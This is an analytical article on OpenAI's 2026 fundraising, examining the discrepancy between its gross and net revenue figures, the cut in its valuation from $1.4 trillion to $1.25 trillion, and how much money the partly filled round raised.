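Dina (2026), in *OpenAI seeks $30bn at a $1.4tn valuation as revenue nears $70bn*, reported the $70 billion figure on 1 October alongside the $1.4 trillion target. CNBC put annualised revenue at $68 billion. One of Bloomberg's sources said it had grown 70% since July, The Straits Times reported.

The Financial Times took its figure from documents OpenAI had shared with its financial backers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. CNBC and Reuters each confirmed the figure with their own source.

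Everyone who explained the discrepancy attributed it to a wish to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. The two companies count sales through partners differently, and somebody had restated OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, though accounts differ on who. The Financial Times' sources, as relayed by the Thai news site RYT9, attributed the attempt to OpenAI's investors. But *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story published by KSL, says that OpenAI itself had indicated the higher figure to investors at a separate event. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives an account between these two, in which investors wanted a like-for-like number and the $70 billion was based on information somebody had shared with them.

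OpenAI probably calculated the $70 billion figure or at least supplied the data for it. An investor would need to know the size of partner sales to add them to OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI does not publish that number. The company also had nine days to correct the figure publicly and did not do so.

OpenAI had itself objected to this way of counting in April. Its chief revenue officer accused Anthropic of overstating a $30 billion run rate by $8 billion through gross accounting on cloud partners' sales, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s $852 billion valuation is under scrutiny from its own investors*. Both companies said they followed standard accounting practice.

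### Gross and net revenue

Gross revenue includes the partners' share of sales, and net revenue excludes it. Suppose a business buys $100 of an AI service through a cloud provider, which keeps $16. An AI company that reports gross revenue records $100 of revenue and a $16 expense, while one that reports net revenue records $84. Both have $84 left to cover their other costs, but the first reports 19% more revenue.

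US accounting rules allow both treatments, but a company can't choose freely between them. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor whom Mills consulted, said the correct treatment depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. A model developer that sells to customers through a cloud provider reports the full price. If the cloud provider is the seller and pays the developer to use its model, the developer reports only that payment.

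The $16 in the example is based on Anthropic, which pays cloud partners about 16% of each dollar it earns through them, according to Reuters' analysis. But a cut of that size cannot explain the $20 billion gap between OpenAI's two revenue figures. Partner sales would have to be $125 billion for 16% of them to equal $20 billion, and OpenAI and its partners supposedly sold only $70 billion in total.

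So OpenAI must be leaving out a much larger part of each partner sale. If its partners kept $80 of every $100, for example, $25 billion of partner sales would produce the $20 billion gap. OpenAI may also leave out some partner sales altogether. Mills writes that OpenAI records only its share of "certain partner sales", while Reuters says it does not include revenue from sales through partners such as Amazon's and Google's cloud services. CNBC's source gave the chipmaker Nvidia as an example of a partner, so the adjustment may cover more than cloud sales.

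Investors could also have put the two companies on the same basis by lowering Anthropic's figure. Partners accounted for half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Reuters. If that still held, subtracting their 16% would reduce its revenue by only 8%. OpenAI's accusation in April implied a reduction of 27%, and the public sources do not resolve the difference. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion in July, or about $60 billion after the 8% reduction. OpenAI's was then about $40 billion gross and $30 billion net. OpenAI was therefore 62% of Anthropic's size on a gross basis and half on a net basis, so the gross comparison was more flattering to OpenAI, which was trying to sell shares.

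### Do the figures fit together?

Bloomberg reported in August that annualised revenue had topped $40 billion. Growth of 70% from $40 billion gives $68 billion, which matches CNBC's figure, and dividing $70 billion by 1.7 gives about $41 billion for July. The August and late September figures therefore seem to be on the same gross basis.

Working back from $50 billion in the same way gives about $29 billion in July. The documents that the Financial Times saw show annualised revenue of about $30 billion at the end of July, according to the financial journalist 鲍 in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*. So OpenAI's revenue grew at about the same rate on either basis.

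| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, July | Just over $40 billion | About $30 billion |
| Annualised revenue, end of September | $68 billion to $70 billion | Close to $50 billion |
| Growth since July | About 70% | About 67% |
| Third-quarter revenue this would imply | About $13.6 billion | About $9.9 billion |

The last row assumes that revenue grew by the same percentage in August as in September. On the net figures, OpenAI would have taken in about $2.5 billion in July, $3.2 billion in August and $4.2 billion in September. These add up to roughly its actual third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion. The total also matches Huxiu's comparison with Anthropic, which had third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, or 1.7 times OpenAI's. On the gross figures, OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would have been more than $3 billion higher than it actually was.

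The $70 billion figure may still be correct as a measure of what customers spent on OpenAI's technology. But a reader who saw it in September and expected OpenAI to report revenue at that rate would have been disappointed.

The same investor presentation gave third-quarter growth rates of 77% for annualised revenue and 107% for the part from business customers, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. The 77% fits growth within the quarter, since it implies annualised revenue of about $28 billion at the end of June, close to the second quarter's average pace of $27 billion. 鲍 describes both rates as increases on a year earlier, but that can't be right, because it would put annualised revenue at $28 billion in September 2025, and Reuters puts it at only $20 billion at the start of 2026.

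The July figures are harder to reconcile. Friar reported a 20% rise from June to July, which would take revenue from $28 billion to about $34 billion, not $30 billion. Sacra puts growth between the start of the quarter and mid-August at 35%, which would bring it to $38 billion. That would require an $8 billion jump in two weeks if July's figure was $30 billion. More likely, some sources use "July" to mean the start of the month or its average, and others its end. This uncertainty does not affect the September figure.

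Business customers matter here because they are the ones likely to buy AI models through a cloud provider. They supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue by the time it reached a $40 billion run rate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Friar told shareholders that the year had begun with a 60-40 split. If sales through partners grew along with the rest of the business market, that would help explain why the gap between gross and net revenue widened from about $10 billion in July to about $20 billion in September.

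### The price as a multiple of revenue

Investors often judge a fast-growing company by its revenue multiple, which is its valuation divided by its annualised revenue. OpenAI had no profits to base a price on, so revenue mattered more than usual.

| Valuation before new money | Multiple of $70 billion | Multiple of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | 20 | 28 |
| $1.25 trillion | 18 | 25 |
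| $1 trillion | 14 | 20 |

An investor who thought in September that 20 times revenue was a fair price, and then learned that revenue was $50 billion, would have offered $1 trillion. That is $400 billion below OpenAI's target and below the $1.2 trillion investors had proposed in mid-September.

But the right revenue figure depends on how the investor chose her multiple of 20. If she chose it because Anthropic's shares cost about 20 times its gross revenue, she should multiply OpenAI's gross revenue of $70 billion, and learning the net figure changes little. If she based it on companies that report net revenue, she should have used $50 billion from the start.

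Even 28 times revenue was below OpenAI's multiple in March, when investors valued the company at $730 billion before new money. That was about 32 times its annualised first-quarter revenue of about $23 billion. Multiples usually fall as a company grows, because large sales are harder to double, so a lower multiple in the autumn was to be expected.

OpenAI expected its annualised revenue to rise 40% by the end of 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Revenue in September Was Lower Than Previously Reported* (2026). Rao (2026), in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*, described the target as an attempt at reassurance. A 40% rise from $50 billion would bring net annualised revenue to $70 billion in December, the same figure the press had reported for September on a gross basis. If OpenAI hit the target, $1.4 trillion would again be 20 times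 revenue, but buyers at that price would have been paying in advance for three months of growth.

### Did investors already have the lower figure?

Some investors must have known about the $50 billion figure. It came from an investor presentation, according to CNBC's source, and the Financial Times found it in documents that OpenAI had given to backers. Anyone who asked for revenue on Anthropic's basis presumably also knew that OpenAI usually calculated its figure differently.

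It's less clear that every investor in the talks knew. Reuters says OpenAI gave the two figures at separate events, but doesn't say when the second took place or who attended. A fund that had heard only the higher number might have believed it until 8 October. It would still have found out before paying, because a buyer of that size would normally ask how a company counts its revenue. OpenAI risked investors discovering the difference themselves and starting to doubt its other numbers, which no lead investor had vouched for.

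The price OpenAI was negotiating two weeks later also suggests that the $50 billion figure did not completely surprise investors. Net revenue was 29% below the $70 billion reported in the press, but the asking price fell only 11%, from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Investors who had relied on the $70 billion figure would probably have demanded a larger cut.

### Share prices on 8 October

Stock market investors had no access to the presentation, and many sold. Wheatley reports that shares in companies that supply AI data centres fell that day. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, lost 8%, and Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, lost 5.5%. Among chipmakers, Intel fell 5.3%, AMD and Broadcom about 4%, and Nvidia 2.9%. The server maker Super Micro Computer fell almost 5%. 鲍 reports larger falls for two makers of optical parts for data centres, Applied Optoelectronics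 (13%) and Coherent (9.6%).

The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell 1.25%, its worst day since mid-August. The broader S&P 500 fell 0.5%. Both indexes had opened lower before the Financial Times published its story, so some of the decline had nothing to do with OpenAI. The losses accelerated after it was published. Futures on US technology shares rebounded the next day, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026).

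The restatement mattered more to Oracle than to Nvidia. Oracle depends on OpenAI to pay its bills, and OpenAI can only pay with money it receives, so the drop from $70 billion to $50 billion gave Oracle's shareholders reason to worry. Nvidia depends on how much computing power the world's AI customers use, and they used the same amount whether OpenAI or a cloud partner recorded the sale. The gross figure is arguably the better measure of that demand. The falls in chip shares are therefore harder to justify by the accounting change alone, though traders may have taken it as a sign that AI companies' other figures were unreliable too.

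### Growth stalled after September

OpenAI's revenue fell short of the growth it had planned for the end of the year. On 3 December the Wall Street Journal reported that annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. According to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), one of the newspaper's sources said this was around 20% below the company's internal forecast.

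The forecast fits the target OpenAI gave investors in October. To grow 40% in three months at a steady rate, the company would have needed to reach about $63 billion by the end of November, and $50 billion is 20% less than that. This match suggests that the November figure is on the same net basis as September's.

The Journal's sources put much of the blame on GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. Neither individuals nor businesses had increased their spending as much as the company expected. But Huxiu dates the model's release to 17 November, almost seven weeks into the two months of flat revenue, so a poor reception cannot explain why revenue was flat in October. With GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled, the company may have had too little new to sell that month, after GPT-6 had brought in customers in September.

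A spokesman replied that OpenAI was still in the "very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential, and that advertising was "scaling rapidly". The company also pointed to cybersecurity products in its comments to Fortune (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). In its published statement, it did not dispute the $50 billion figure. Advertising is too small to make up the shortfall soon. Even at Friar's post-Cyber Monday rate of $3 billion, it supplied about 6% of annualised revenue, and OpenAI was some $13 billion behind its plan.

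Investors negotiating in October could not have known any of this. OpenAI's net revenue had just grown 77% in a quarter and was forecast to grow another 40% in the next. By December its annualised revenue had stopped growing, and OpenAI was still trying to sell shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 25 times that revenue.

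## How did the price come down to $1.25 trillion?

On Monday 19 October 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI was seeking a valuation above $1.4 trillion. By Thursday CNBC and Bloomberg were reporting $1.25 trillion. The Financial Times reported that some investors had resisted the higher price, which is probably why OpenAI lowered it. But nobody has published an account of the bargaining, and OpenAI declined to comment.

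### The last week at $1.4 trillion

In the week of 12 October, OpenAI met several long-term investment funds and sovereign wealth funds, and Anthropic held an investor day. 赵 relays these details from Reuters in *报道：OpenAI 计划在Anthropic上市前加快融资步伐*. Reuters' sources said the round was moving much faster than deals of its size usually do. SoftBank, MGX and other existing shareholders were discussing whether to take part.

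OpenAI wanted commitments before Anthropic's stock market listing, which investors expected in mid-November. Some investors told Reuters they saw the rush as an attempt to secure money that might otherwise go to Anthropic. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO* adds that OpenAI hoped to avoid direct comparison with the accounts Anthropic was about to publish. OpenAI also had data centres to pay for and wanted a reserve in case a worse market delayed its own listing again.

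All this put OpenAI in a weak bargaining position. A fund that disliked the price could wait a few weeks and buy Anthropic shares instead, while OpenAI was trying to finish before then.

Reuters' story still gave the old price. 赵 describes the $1.4 trillion-plus as OpenAI's value after the round, which is consistent with the old price of $1.4 trillion plus $30 billion of new money, or $1.43 trillion. So the cut became public within three days of that story, though OpenAI may have decided on it earlier without Reuters' sources knowing.

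(The figure of $1.25 trillion also appears in a headline from the day before the cut, in EconoTimes' *Reported OpenAI Funding Talks Put $1.25 Trillion Contract in Focus* (2026). This is a coincidence. The article is about a bet on the website Polymarket, which pays out if OpenAI reaches that valuation by the end of the year on a separate measure of private share prices.)

### The reports of 22 October

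CNBC was the first to report that OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, with investors from the UAE and Coatue leading. Bloomberg put the reduction at $150 billion and said Coatue was in talks to co-lead. Dina, who compared the three accounts on 25 October, reported that the Financial Times also described resistance from investors.

The three outlets agreed on the price, but the amount OpenAI would raise was less certain. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI wanted "at least" $30 billion in September, so CNBC's report of "up to" $30 billion presented the earlier minimum as a maximum. *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* (Young, 2026), which followed the Financial Times, still gave the target as $30 billion on 23 October. The Financial Times gave a figure of about $20 billion on 30 October, when it reported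 that some investors had reduced their commitments. The valuation stayed at $1.25 trillion, and because the lower figure reflects a later development, it doesn't contradict CNBC's report.

OpenAI told investors on Thursday 22 October that it wanted signatures by Friday 30 October, giving them eight days to commit to a round whose final size it was still working out. Companies often set deadlines when funds are waiting to see what the others do. Investors had reason to wait because OpenAI was offering a fixed price without a lead investor.

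The evidence that investors resisted is weaker than the evidence for the new price. Dina attributes the report of resistance to documents the Financial Times had seen. Documents sent to potential investors normally state the price on offer and would be unlikely to record that buyers had refused the previous one. The newspaper may have learned of the resistance from people involved. Neither Dina nor Young names an investor who objected or gives a price that any of them proposed instead.

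### Who led the round?

Neither of the reported leads was new to OpenAI. MGX, the best known of the UAE investors, had co-led the last part of the March round. Coatue had invested in earlier rounds but had never led one. It invested alongside SoftBank in the $40 billion round of 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI lists it as a participant in the March round but not as a co-lead. Coatue was also not among the firms that Stanciuc named on 5 October.

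Versions of the same CNBC story differ on Coatue's role. 凤凰网 describes Coatue and the UAE investors as joint leads, while *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the UAE investors as leading and Coatue as expected to participate. On 30 October the Financial Times reported that UAE investors would probably be the largest backers, and that Coatue, Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz planned to invest. The UAE investors' lead is well supported. Coatue certainly discussed sharing it, but it's uncertain whether it did.

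Wheatley also writes that the UAE investors made the first approach to OpenAI in September. If so, the investors who had proposed about $1.2 trillion ended up leading the round at only slightly more. But 凤凰网, in its version of the CNBC story, and Young, who draws on the Financial Times, say only that "investors" made the approach. Wheatley may have combined two separate facts.

Existing shareholders usually like a high headline price, but a lead investor that is buying heavily has a stronger reason to want a low one. Suppose a fund put $1 billion into OpenAI in March and is now buying another $3 billion of shares. The cut from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion lowers the paper value of its old shares by $176 million, but saves the fund $360 million on the new ones, which would have cost $3.36 billion at the higher price.

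### What the lower price cost OpenAI

The asking price fell 10.7%. The table shows the effect on a $30 billion round, using the number of shares implied by the March round and ignoring any issued since.

| | At $1.4 trillion | At $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation including new money | $1.43 trillion | $1.28 trillion |
| Price per share | About $1,130 | About $1,009 |
| Rise since March | 64% | 47% |
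| New shares needed to raise $30 billion | 26.5 million | 29.7 million |
| Part of the company sold | 2.10% | 2.34% |

If OpenAI was worth $1.4 trillion before the round, investors paying the lower price would get shares worth $33.5 billion for their $30 billion. This would cost existing owners $3.5 billion, or only 0.25% of the value of their shares.

Selling fewer shares makes a bigger difference. If OpenAI raised only $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, it would sell 1.57% of itself, less than it had planned to sell at the higher price, but it would also have $10 billion less to spend.

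The cut looks larger when measured against the gains of investors who bought in March. They would have had a paper gain of 64% in about seven months at $1.4 trillion, but had 47% at $1.25 trillion, a reduction of more than a quarter. Friar, the finance chief, presented the price as an increase in November, when she said the valuation was almost one and a half times March's, according to EconoTimes.

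### How far did each side move?

The new price of $1.25 trillion was $150 billion below OpenAI's asking price and $250 billion below the $1.5 trillion that OpenAI reportedly thought it was worth. If the investors' September figure of $1.2 trillion also excluded new money, the new price was $50 billion above it. The asking price had been $200 billion above the investors' figure, with a midpoint of $1.3 trillion.

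Some investors may not have raised their offer at all, if $1.2 trillion was only the bottom of the range they had in mind. But if the $1.2 trillion included $30 billion of new money, the investors had effectively offered $1.17 trillion and then raised their offer by $80 billion.

OpenAI's revenue also grew during the talks, and it grew faster than investors' offers. In mid-September the latest full month was August, when annualised revenue was probably about $38 billion by OpenAI's own way of counting. An offer of $1.2 trillion was then about 31 times revenue. By late October investors had September's figure of close to $50 billion, and $1.25 trillion was about 25 times that. The August figure is an estimate, but it would have to be badly wrong for the multiple not to have fallen.

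### The computing deal in the UAE

While it was selling shares, OpenAI was also negotiating a separate commercial agreement for more computing capacity in the UAE, one person told CNBC. On 30 October the Financial Times reported a closer connection, saying the investment deal would include an option, but no obligation, for OpenAI to lease new capacity in the region.

The two sides were already working together on the Stargate data centres in the UAE. OpenAI told investors in February that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The $30 billion round would cover 5% of that, so access to data centres on good terms could matter to OpenAI as much as its share price.

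No published account shows that the lease talks affected the share price, but they could have raised or lowered it. UAE investors who expected to earn rent from OpenAI might have accepted a higher valuation, in which case $1.25 trillion overstates what they thought the shares alone were worth. Or OpenAI might have sold them cheaper shares in return for capacity.

The second possibility is a poor explanation for the cut because every buyer got the lower price. If OpenAI was worth $1.4 trillion, the discount was worth about $1.2 billion to UAE investors putting in $10 billion. To give it to them through the share price, OpenAI had to offer all buyers the same discount, at a total cost of $3.5 billion. Paying slightly more rent would have rewarded the UAE side for less money and kept the headline price at $1.4 trillion.

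The first possibility is harder to dismiss. A small change in the terms of a large lease could easily be worth more than $1.2 billion, and neither OpenAI nor its UAE partners have published those terms. The price Coatue paid would be better evidence of what the shares were worth to a purely financial investor, because Coatue has no reported part in the computing deal. But the size of its investment isn't public.

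### Did resistance from investors cause the cut?

Several outlets reported that OpenAI lowered the price and found investors willing to discuss leading the round. The Financial Times reported the resistance. The idea that this resistance led to the lower price is an inference, though an easy one, since a company rarely lowers its price when enough buyers are willing to pay it. The newspaper made the connection more directly in the December report that Kitson relayed, which blamed limited investor interest.

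It's much less clear who proposed $1.25 trillion. The UAE investors or Coatue may have made it a condition of leading, as lead investors often do. The UAE funds had been discussing the round at $1.4 trillion in early October, and the first reports that they were leading it also gave the lower price. But OpenAI could also have lowered the price itself after too many funds declined, and then found its leads. Both versions fit the published dates.

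The Financial Times' report on OpenAI's revenue, published two weeks earlier, may have given reluctant investors another argument, but OpenAI was still seeking $1.4 trillion or more eleven days after the report.

The stock market explains the timing less well than it first appears to. US technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value on 22 October, Young reports, the day news of the lower price came out. By then OpenAI was already asking investors for signatures, so it had probably settled on the price before that day's trading ended. At the start of the week, Reuters had described technology shares as volatile and investors as worried about rising interest rates, so earlier swings could have played a part.

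## How much money came in at the lower price?

Investors had paid OpenAI about $11 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation by 6 November 2026, and one report six days later put the total at $15 billion. OpenAI originally wanted at least $30 billion. In early December it was still looking for buyers, with a reduced target of up to $20 billion.

### Was it $11 billion or $15 billion?

The $11 billion figure is well supported. Bloomberg's sources said investors wired the money on Friday 6 November, a week after OpenAI's deadline for signatures. Reuters also reported the figure, citing its own source, in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Up to $9 billion more could follow, and Deutscher wrote that the round might nearly double within weeks.

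On 12 November CNBC reported that OpenAI had raised $15 billion. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reproduces a post on X that relayed the total but not who had supplied the extra $4 billion or whether OpenAI had received it.

The Financial Times gave the lower figure again on 1 December. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as the amount "secured so far in a first close". The newspaper may have repeated the size of the November payment without counting later money, in which case CNBC could also be right. Or CNBC may have counted promises as well as payments. The safest reading is that OpenAI had received at least $11 billion, enough to buy about 0.9% of the company.

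### How the target shrank

| Date of report | Amount sought | Valuation before new money | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | At least $30 billion | About $1.4 trillion | Bloomberg |
| 22 October | Up to $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | CNBC |
| 30 October | About $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Financial Times |
| 6 November | Up to $20 billion, with $11 billion paid | $1.25 trillion | Bloomberg |
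| 1 December | Up to $20 billion, with more time to commit | $1.25 trillion | Financial Times |

OpenAI cut the price by 11% and the amount it sought to raise by a third, so the lower price did not attract enough buyers for everything it had first offered. The $11 billion is 37% of the September minimum and 55% of the revised target. If CNBC's figure of $15 billion is right, those percentages rise to 50% and 75%.

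The change from "at least" $30 billion to "up to" $20 billion also let OpenAI present almost any amount as a success. The $20 billion figure became public on 30 October, the day signatures were due, so OpenAI probably knew by then roughly how much investors would commit.

### What a first close is for

A first close lets a company collect money from investors who are ready without waiting for the rest, and it commits those investors before they can change their minds. OpenAI had reason to want this in early November, because Anthropic was about to list and nobody knew how its shares would perform. They began trading on 19 November, 13 days after the money reached OpenAI.

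A first close can also persuade hesitant funds to invest in a round where every investor would prefer someone else to buy first. But it also gives them a reason to wait. A fund that had not signed by 6 November could watch Anthropic's listing, buy OpenAI shares at the $1.25 trillion valuation if the listing went well, and decline to invest if it didn't. Anthropic listed at a lower valuation than investors had expected, and OpenAI still had between $5 billion and $9 billion of shares to sell.

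### Why was the round only partly full?

Weak demand is the best-supported explanation for OpenAI's lower target. The Financial Times, which spoke to six people familiar with the fundraising, reported that OpenAI cut the target because demand fell short. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors were frustrated by how little they could see of OpenAI's finances and worried about how fast it was spending. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

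The adviser's first remark is the more useful one, since advisers know what their own clients want. Individuals put just over $3 billion into OpenAI in March, so wealthy people had recently been willing to buy its shares. But this is only one adviser, and individuals supplied less than 3% of the money raised in March. The remark about arm twisting may be second-hand, because nothing in the account indicates that the adviser took part in OpenAI's talks with its shareholders.

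Buyers also had to consider what the shares would fetch at the IPO. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment towards AI improved. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) goes further and argues that an IPO would most likely fall far short of that valuation. Pejic is a commentator on technology investing and does not claim to know what buyers had offered. But a fund that shared his view would do better to wait and buy at the IPO.

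Even investors who expected a higher listing price might have thought this round left too little room for profit. In April, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said that backing OpenAI's March round meant assuming an IPO valuation of at least $1.2 trillion, according to The Next Web. That is 41% above the March round's $852 billion valuation. The new round would value OpenAI at $1.27 trillion if it raised the full $20 billion, so the same margin would require an IPO at about $1.8 trillion. Anthropic, with higher revenue, had just listed at $1.5 trillion. A buyer in November might have accepted a smaller margin than a buyer in March because the wait was shorter.

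OpenAI answered these doubts by telling investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026. To reach that, it would have to average $8.75 billion a month, about twice what it was earning in November.

Slow paperwork could explain part of the gap. Large funds often need approval from several committees, and the UAE investors were also negotiating an option for OpenAI to lease computing capacity. If CNBC's $15 billion is correct, some money may have arrived a few days late. But OpenAI gave investors more time to commit, which suggests that some had not yet promised money. Reuters' sources had also said in October that the round was moving unusually fast.

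The remaining possibility is that OpenAI chose to sell less. If the company was worth its original asking price of $1.4 trillion, selling $10 billion less stock at $1.25 trillion would save existing owners about $1.2 billion. It also had other sources of money, including the unpaid parts of the March round. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that it was considering borrowing.

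OpenAI needed cash, though. The Information reported, according to Radar Digital, that the company could burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. At the 2027 rate, $11 billion would last just over three months, until around early April if spent from January 2027. The full $20 billion would last six months, roughly the period the bridge round was meant to cover, since OpenAI now planned to list in the first half of 2027. Amazon's outstanding $35 billion is conditional, so it might not arrive in time.

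A company with too many buyers doesn't need to extend its deadline. OpenAI had too many in August 2025, when it really did limit a round and had to ration the shares, as Fortune reported. A spokesperson also called the March round "oversubscribed", according to The Standard's *OpenAI’s US$852 billion valuation faces investor scrutiny amid strategy shift*.

### Who took part?

When the first money arrived, press reports named only two participants, SoftBank and MGX. Ehsan lists both but adds that OpenAI had not disclosed the lead investors or the terms. On 1 December the Financial Times named six expected participants, including SoftBank and MGX, so its list seems to mix investors who had already paid with others who had not.

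| Investor | Position in October | Position in November and December |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Discussing an investment | Took part |
| MGX | Discussing an investment with other UAE funds | Took part |
| Coatue | In talks to co-lead | Expected to take part |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Discussing an investment | Expected to take part |
| Sequoia Capital | Planning to invest | Expected to take part |
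| Founders Fund | Planning to invest | Expected to take part |
| BlackRock | Discussing an investment | Not named |
| University of California | Discussing an investment | Not named |
| Thrive Capital | Discussing an investment | Not named |

The October reports described Coatue as leading or co-leading the round, but whether it had paid anything by December is unclear. BlackRock's absence from the list doesn't prove that it declined, because the newspaper may have named only some of the expected investors. Deutscher mentions Microsoft as a possible participant, apparently because it had joined at least four earlier rounds.

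No outlet has published how much each investor contributed. In early October, one of Bloomberg's sources said the UAE funds might together invest up to $10 billion. If they had paid the full $10 billion by 6 November, SoftBank and the other investors would have contributed only about $1 billion between them. More likely, the UAE funds committed less than $10 billion or planned to pay part of it later.

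The share of the money that came from existing shareholders is also unknown, but it was probably large. SoftBank and MGX already owned OpenAI shares, and every other investor in the table, except possibly Founders Fund, took part in the March round.

### Why existing owners' money is weaker evidence

A new investor makes money only if the shares end up worth more than it paid. An existing owner may also buy to protect the shares it already has. If a round fails publicly, those shares could lose value and the company could run short of cash.

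SoftBank's position shows how strong this motive can be. It agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares in the March round, and at $1.25 trillion those shares are worth about $44 billion. If SoftBank expected a failed round to reduce OpenAI's value by 5%, it would expect to lose $2.2 billion on the March shares alone. If investing another $1 billion could prevent the failure, it would make sense even if the new shares were worth only half their price, because SoftBank would lose $500 million instead of $2.2 billion. This holds only if the round would fail without SoftBank's money, which is plausible for one of the largest shareholders.

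Existing owners have an advantage in judging the price because they have followed the company for longer and have usually seen more of its accounts, so a refusal from one of them is especially bad news. When an existing owner buys, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it likes the price or is defending an old investment. A large purchase by a fund with no OpenAI shares would be much better evidence that $1.25 trillion was a fair price, but the press has not identified one.

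### What Friar said about the price and investors' concerns

Friar, the finance chief, confirmed the $1.25 trillion valuation in a television interview on 6 November and said it did not include the new money. She also said the round remained open, according to EconoTimes. Unlike the valuation, the figure for the amount raised still comes from unnamed sources.

Friar said the price had risen almost 50% since March, and she disputed reports that OpenAI had first asked for more. Her figure fairly measures the gain per share, though OpenAI's revenue had grown faster than its valuation.

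In early December, Friar told an AI event in San Francisco that investors asked her most about trust and about how OpenAI would make money from its products, according to CFi.CN's *OpenAI CFO直言：信任与变现成投资者最大关切* (2026). On the second question, she pointed to ChatGPT's many free users and the company's advertising business. She said OpenAI was spending on AI to create future revenue, not an immediate return.

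She disagreed with an investor in both companies who had told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO. She also said she would still welcome suitable investors, which suggests that OpenAI had not decided to stop selling shares.

Friar explained trust mainly in terms of safety. She said OpenAI would hold back a model it judged too powerful and not ready, and would answer for that decision to customers, regulators and governments. The investors who spoke to the Financial Times complained instead that they could not see enough of OpenAI's finances. Neither Friar's reported remarks nor OpenAI's reply to the newspaper included a promise to publish fuller accounts before the IPO.

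## Did investors mark down OpenAI alone or AI companies in general?

Investors marked down both, at different times. Just before OpenAI cut its price, technology shares were almost level with late September, so the market explains little of the drop from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The market mattered more in late October, when some investors reduced their commitments during a much larger sell-off. By November most of the reluctance concerned OpenAI itself, since Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares in the same weak market while OpenAI was still short of buyers for its last few billion.

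### Technology shares during the talks

The Nasdaq Composite is an index of nearly all shares on the Nasdaq exchange, and technology companies dominate it. It closed at 26,797.54 on 29 September, the day OpenAI's $1.4 trillion target became public, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower amid AI safety concerns, poor economic data* (2026). The later closes in the table come from The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026) and ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). The closes for 16 and 21 October were calculated by taking the next trading day's close and reversing that day's change.

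| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Compared with 29 September | Latest reported price for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 26,798 | – | $1.4 trillion |
| 16 October | 26,140 | 2.5% lower | $1.4 trillion |
| 19 October | 26,431 | 1.4% lower | $1.4 trillion |
| 21 October | 26,703 | 0.4% lower | $1.4 trillion |
| 22 October | 26,009 | 2.9% lower | $1.25 trillion |

Most of the fall came on 22 October, when OpenAI was already asking investors to sign at the lower price. The day before, 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Up 0.46% as Nasdaq Leads the Market Higher* (2026) described the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, as near record levels.

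OpenAI may have decided on the cut after the week that ended on 16 October, when the Nasdaq fell 2.5%, its worst week since late June. A 2.5% fall from $1.4 trillion would be $35 billion, less than a quarter of the $150 billion cut. The market could account for the whole cut only if OpenAI's value had moved more than four times as much as the index.

Some shares do move that much, as CoreWeave's and Oracle's did on 8 October. But traders that day were reacting to news about OpenAI's own revenue, so those falls are weak evidence of how OpenAI's value responds to the market in general.

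Higher interest rates are a better argument for a large effect. The Straits Times reported that investors feared they would curb spending on AI data centres. Higher rates also make future profits worth less today. If investors require a return of 10% a year, $100 of profit ten years away is worth $38.55 today. If they require 11%, it is worth $35.22, almost 9% less. The value of $100 of profit due in a year would fall by less than 1%. OpenAI's profits, if it makes any, are years away, so its value could fall by 10% while an index full of profitable companies barely changed. But no report describes an investor in the talks making this argument.

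### The sell-off after the price cut

Young traces the losses of 22 October to worries about paying for the AI boom. Meta had said it needed to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" to sustain its AI investment, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had warned that a "scarcity of capital" was slowing the construction of AI infrastructure. Most US shares rose that day, according to ABC News, so investors were selling AI shares in particular.

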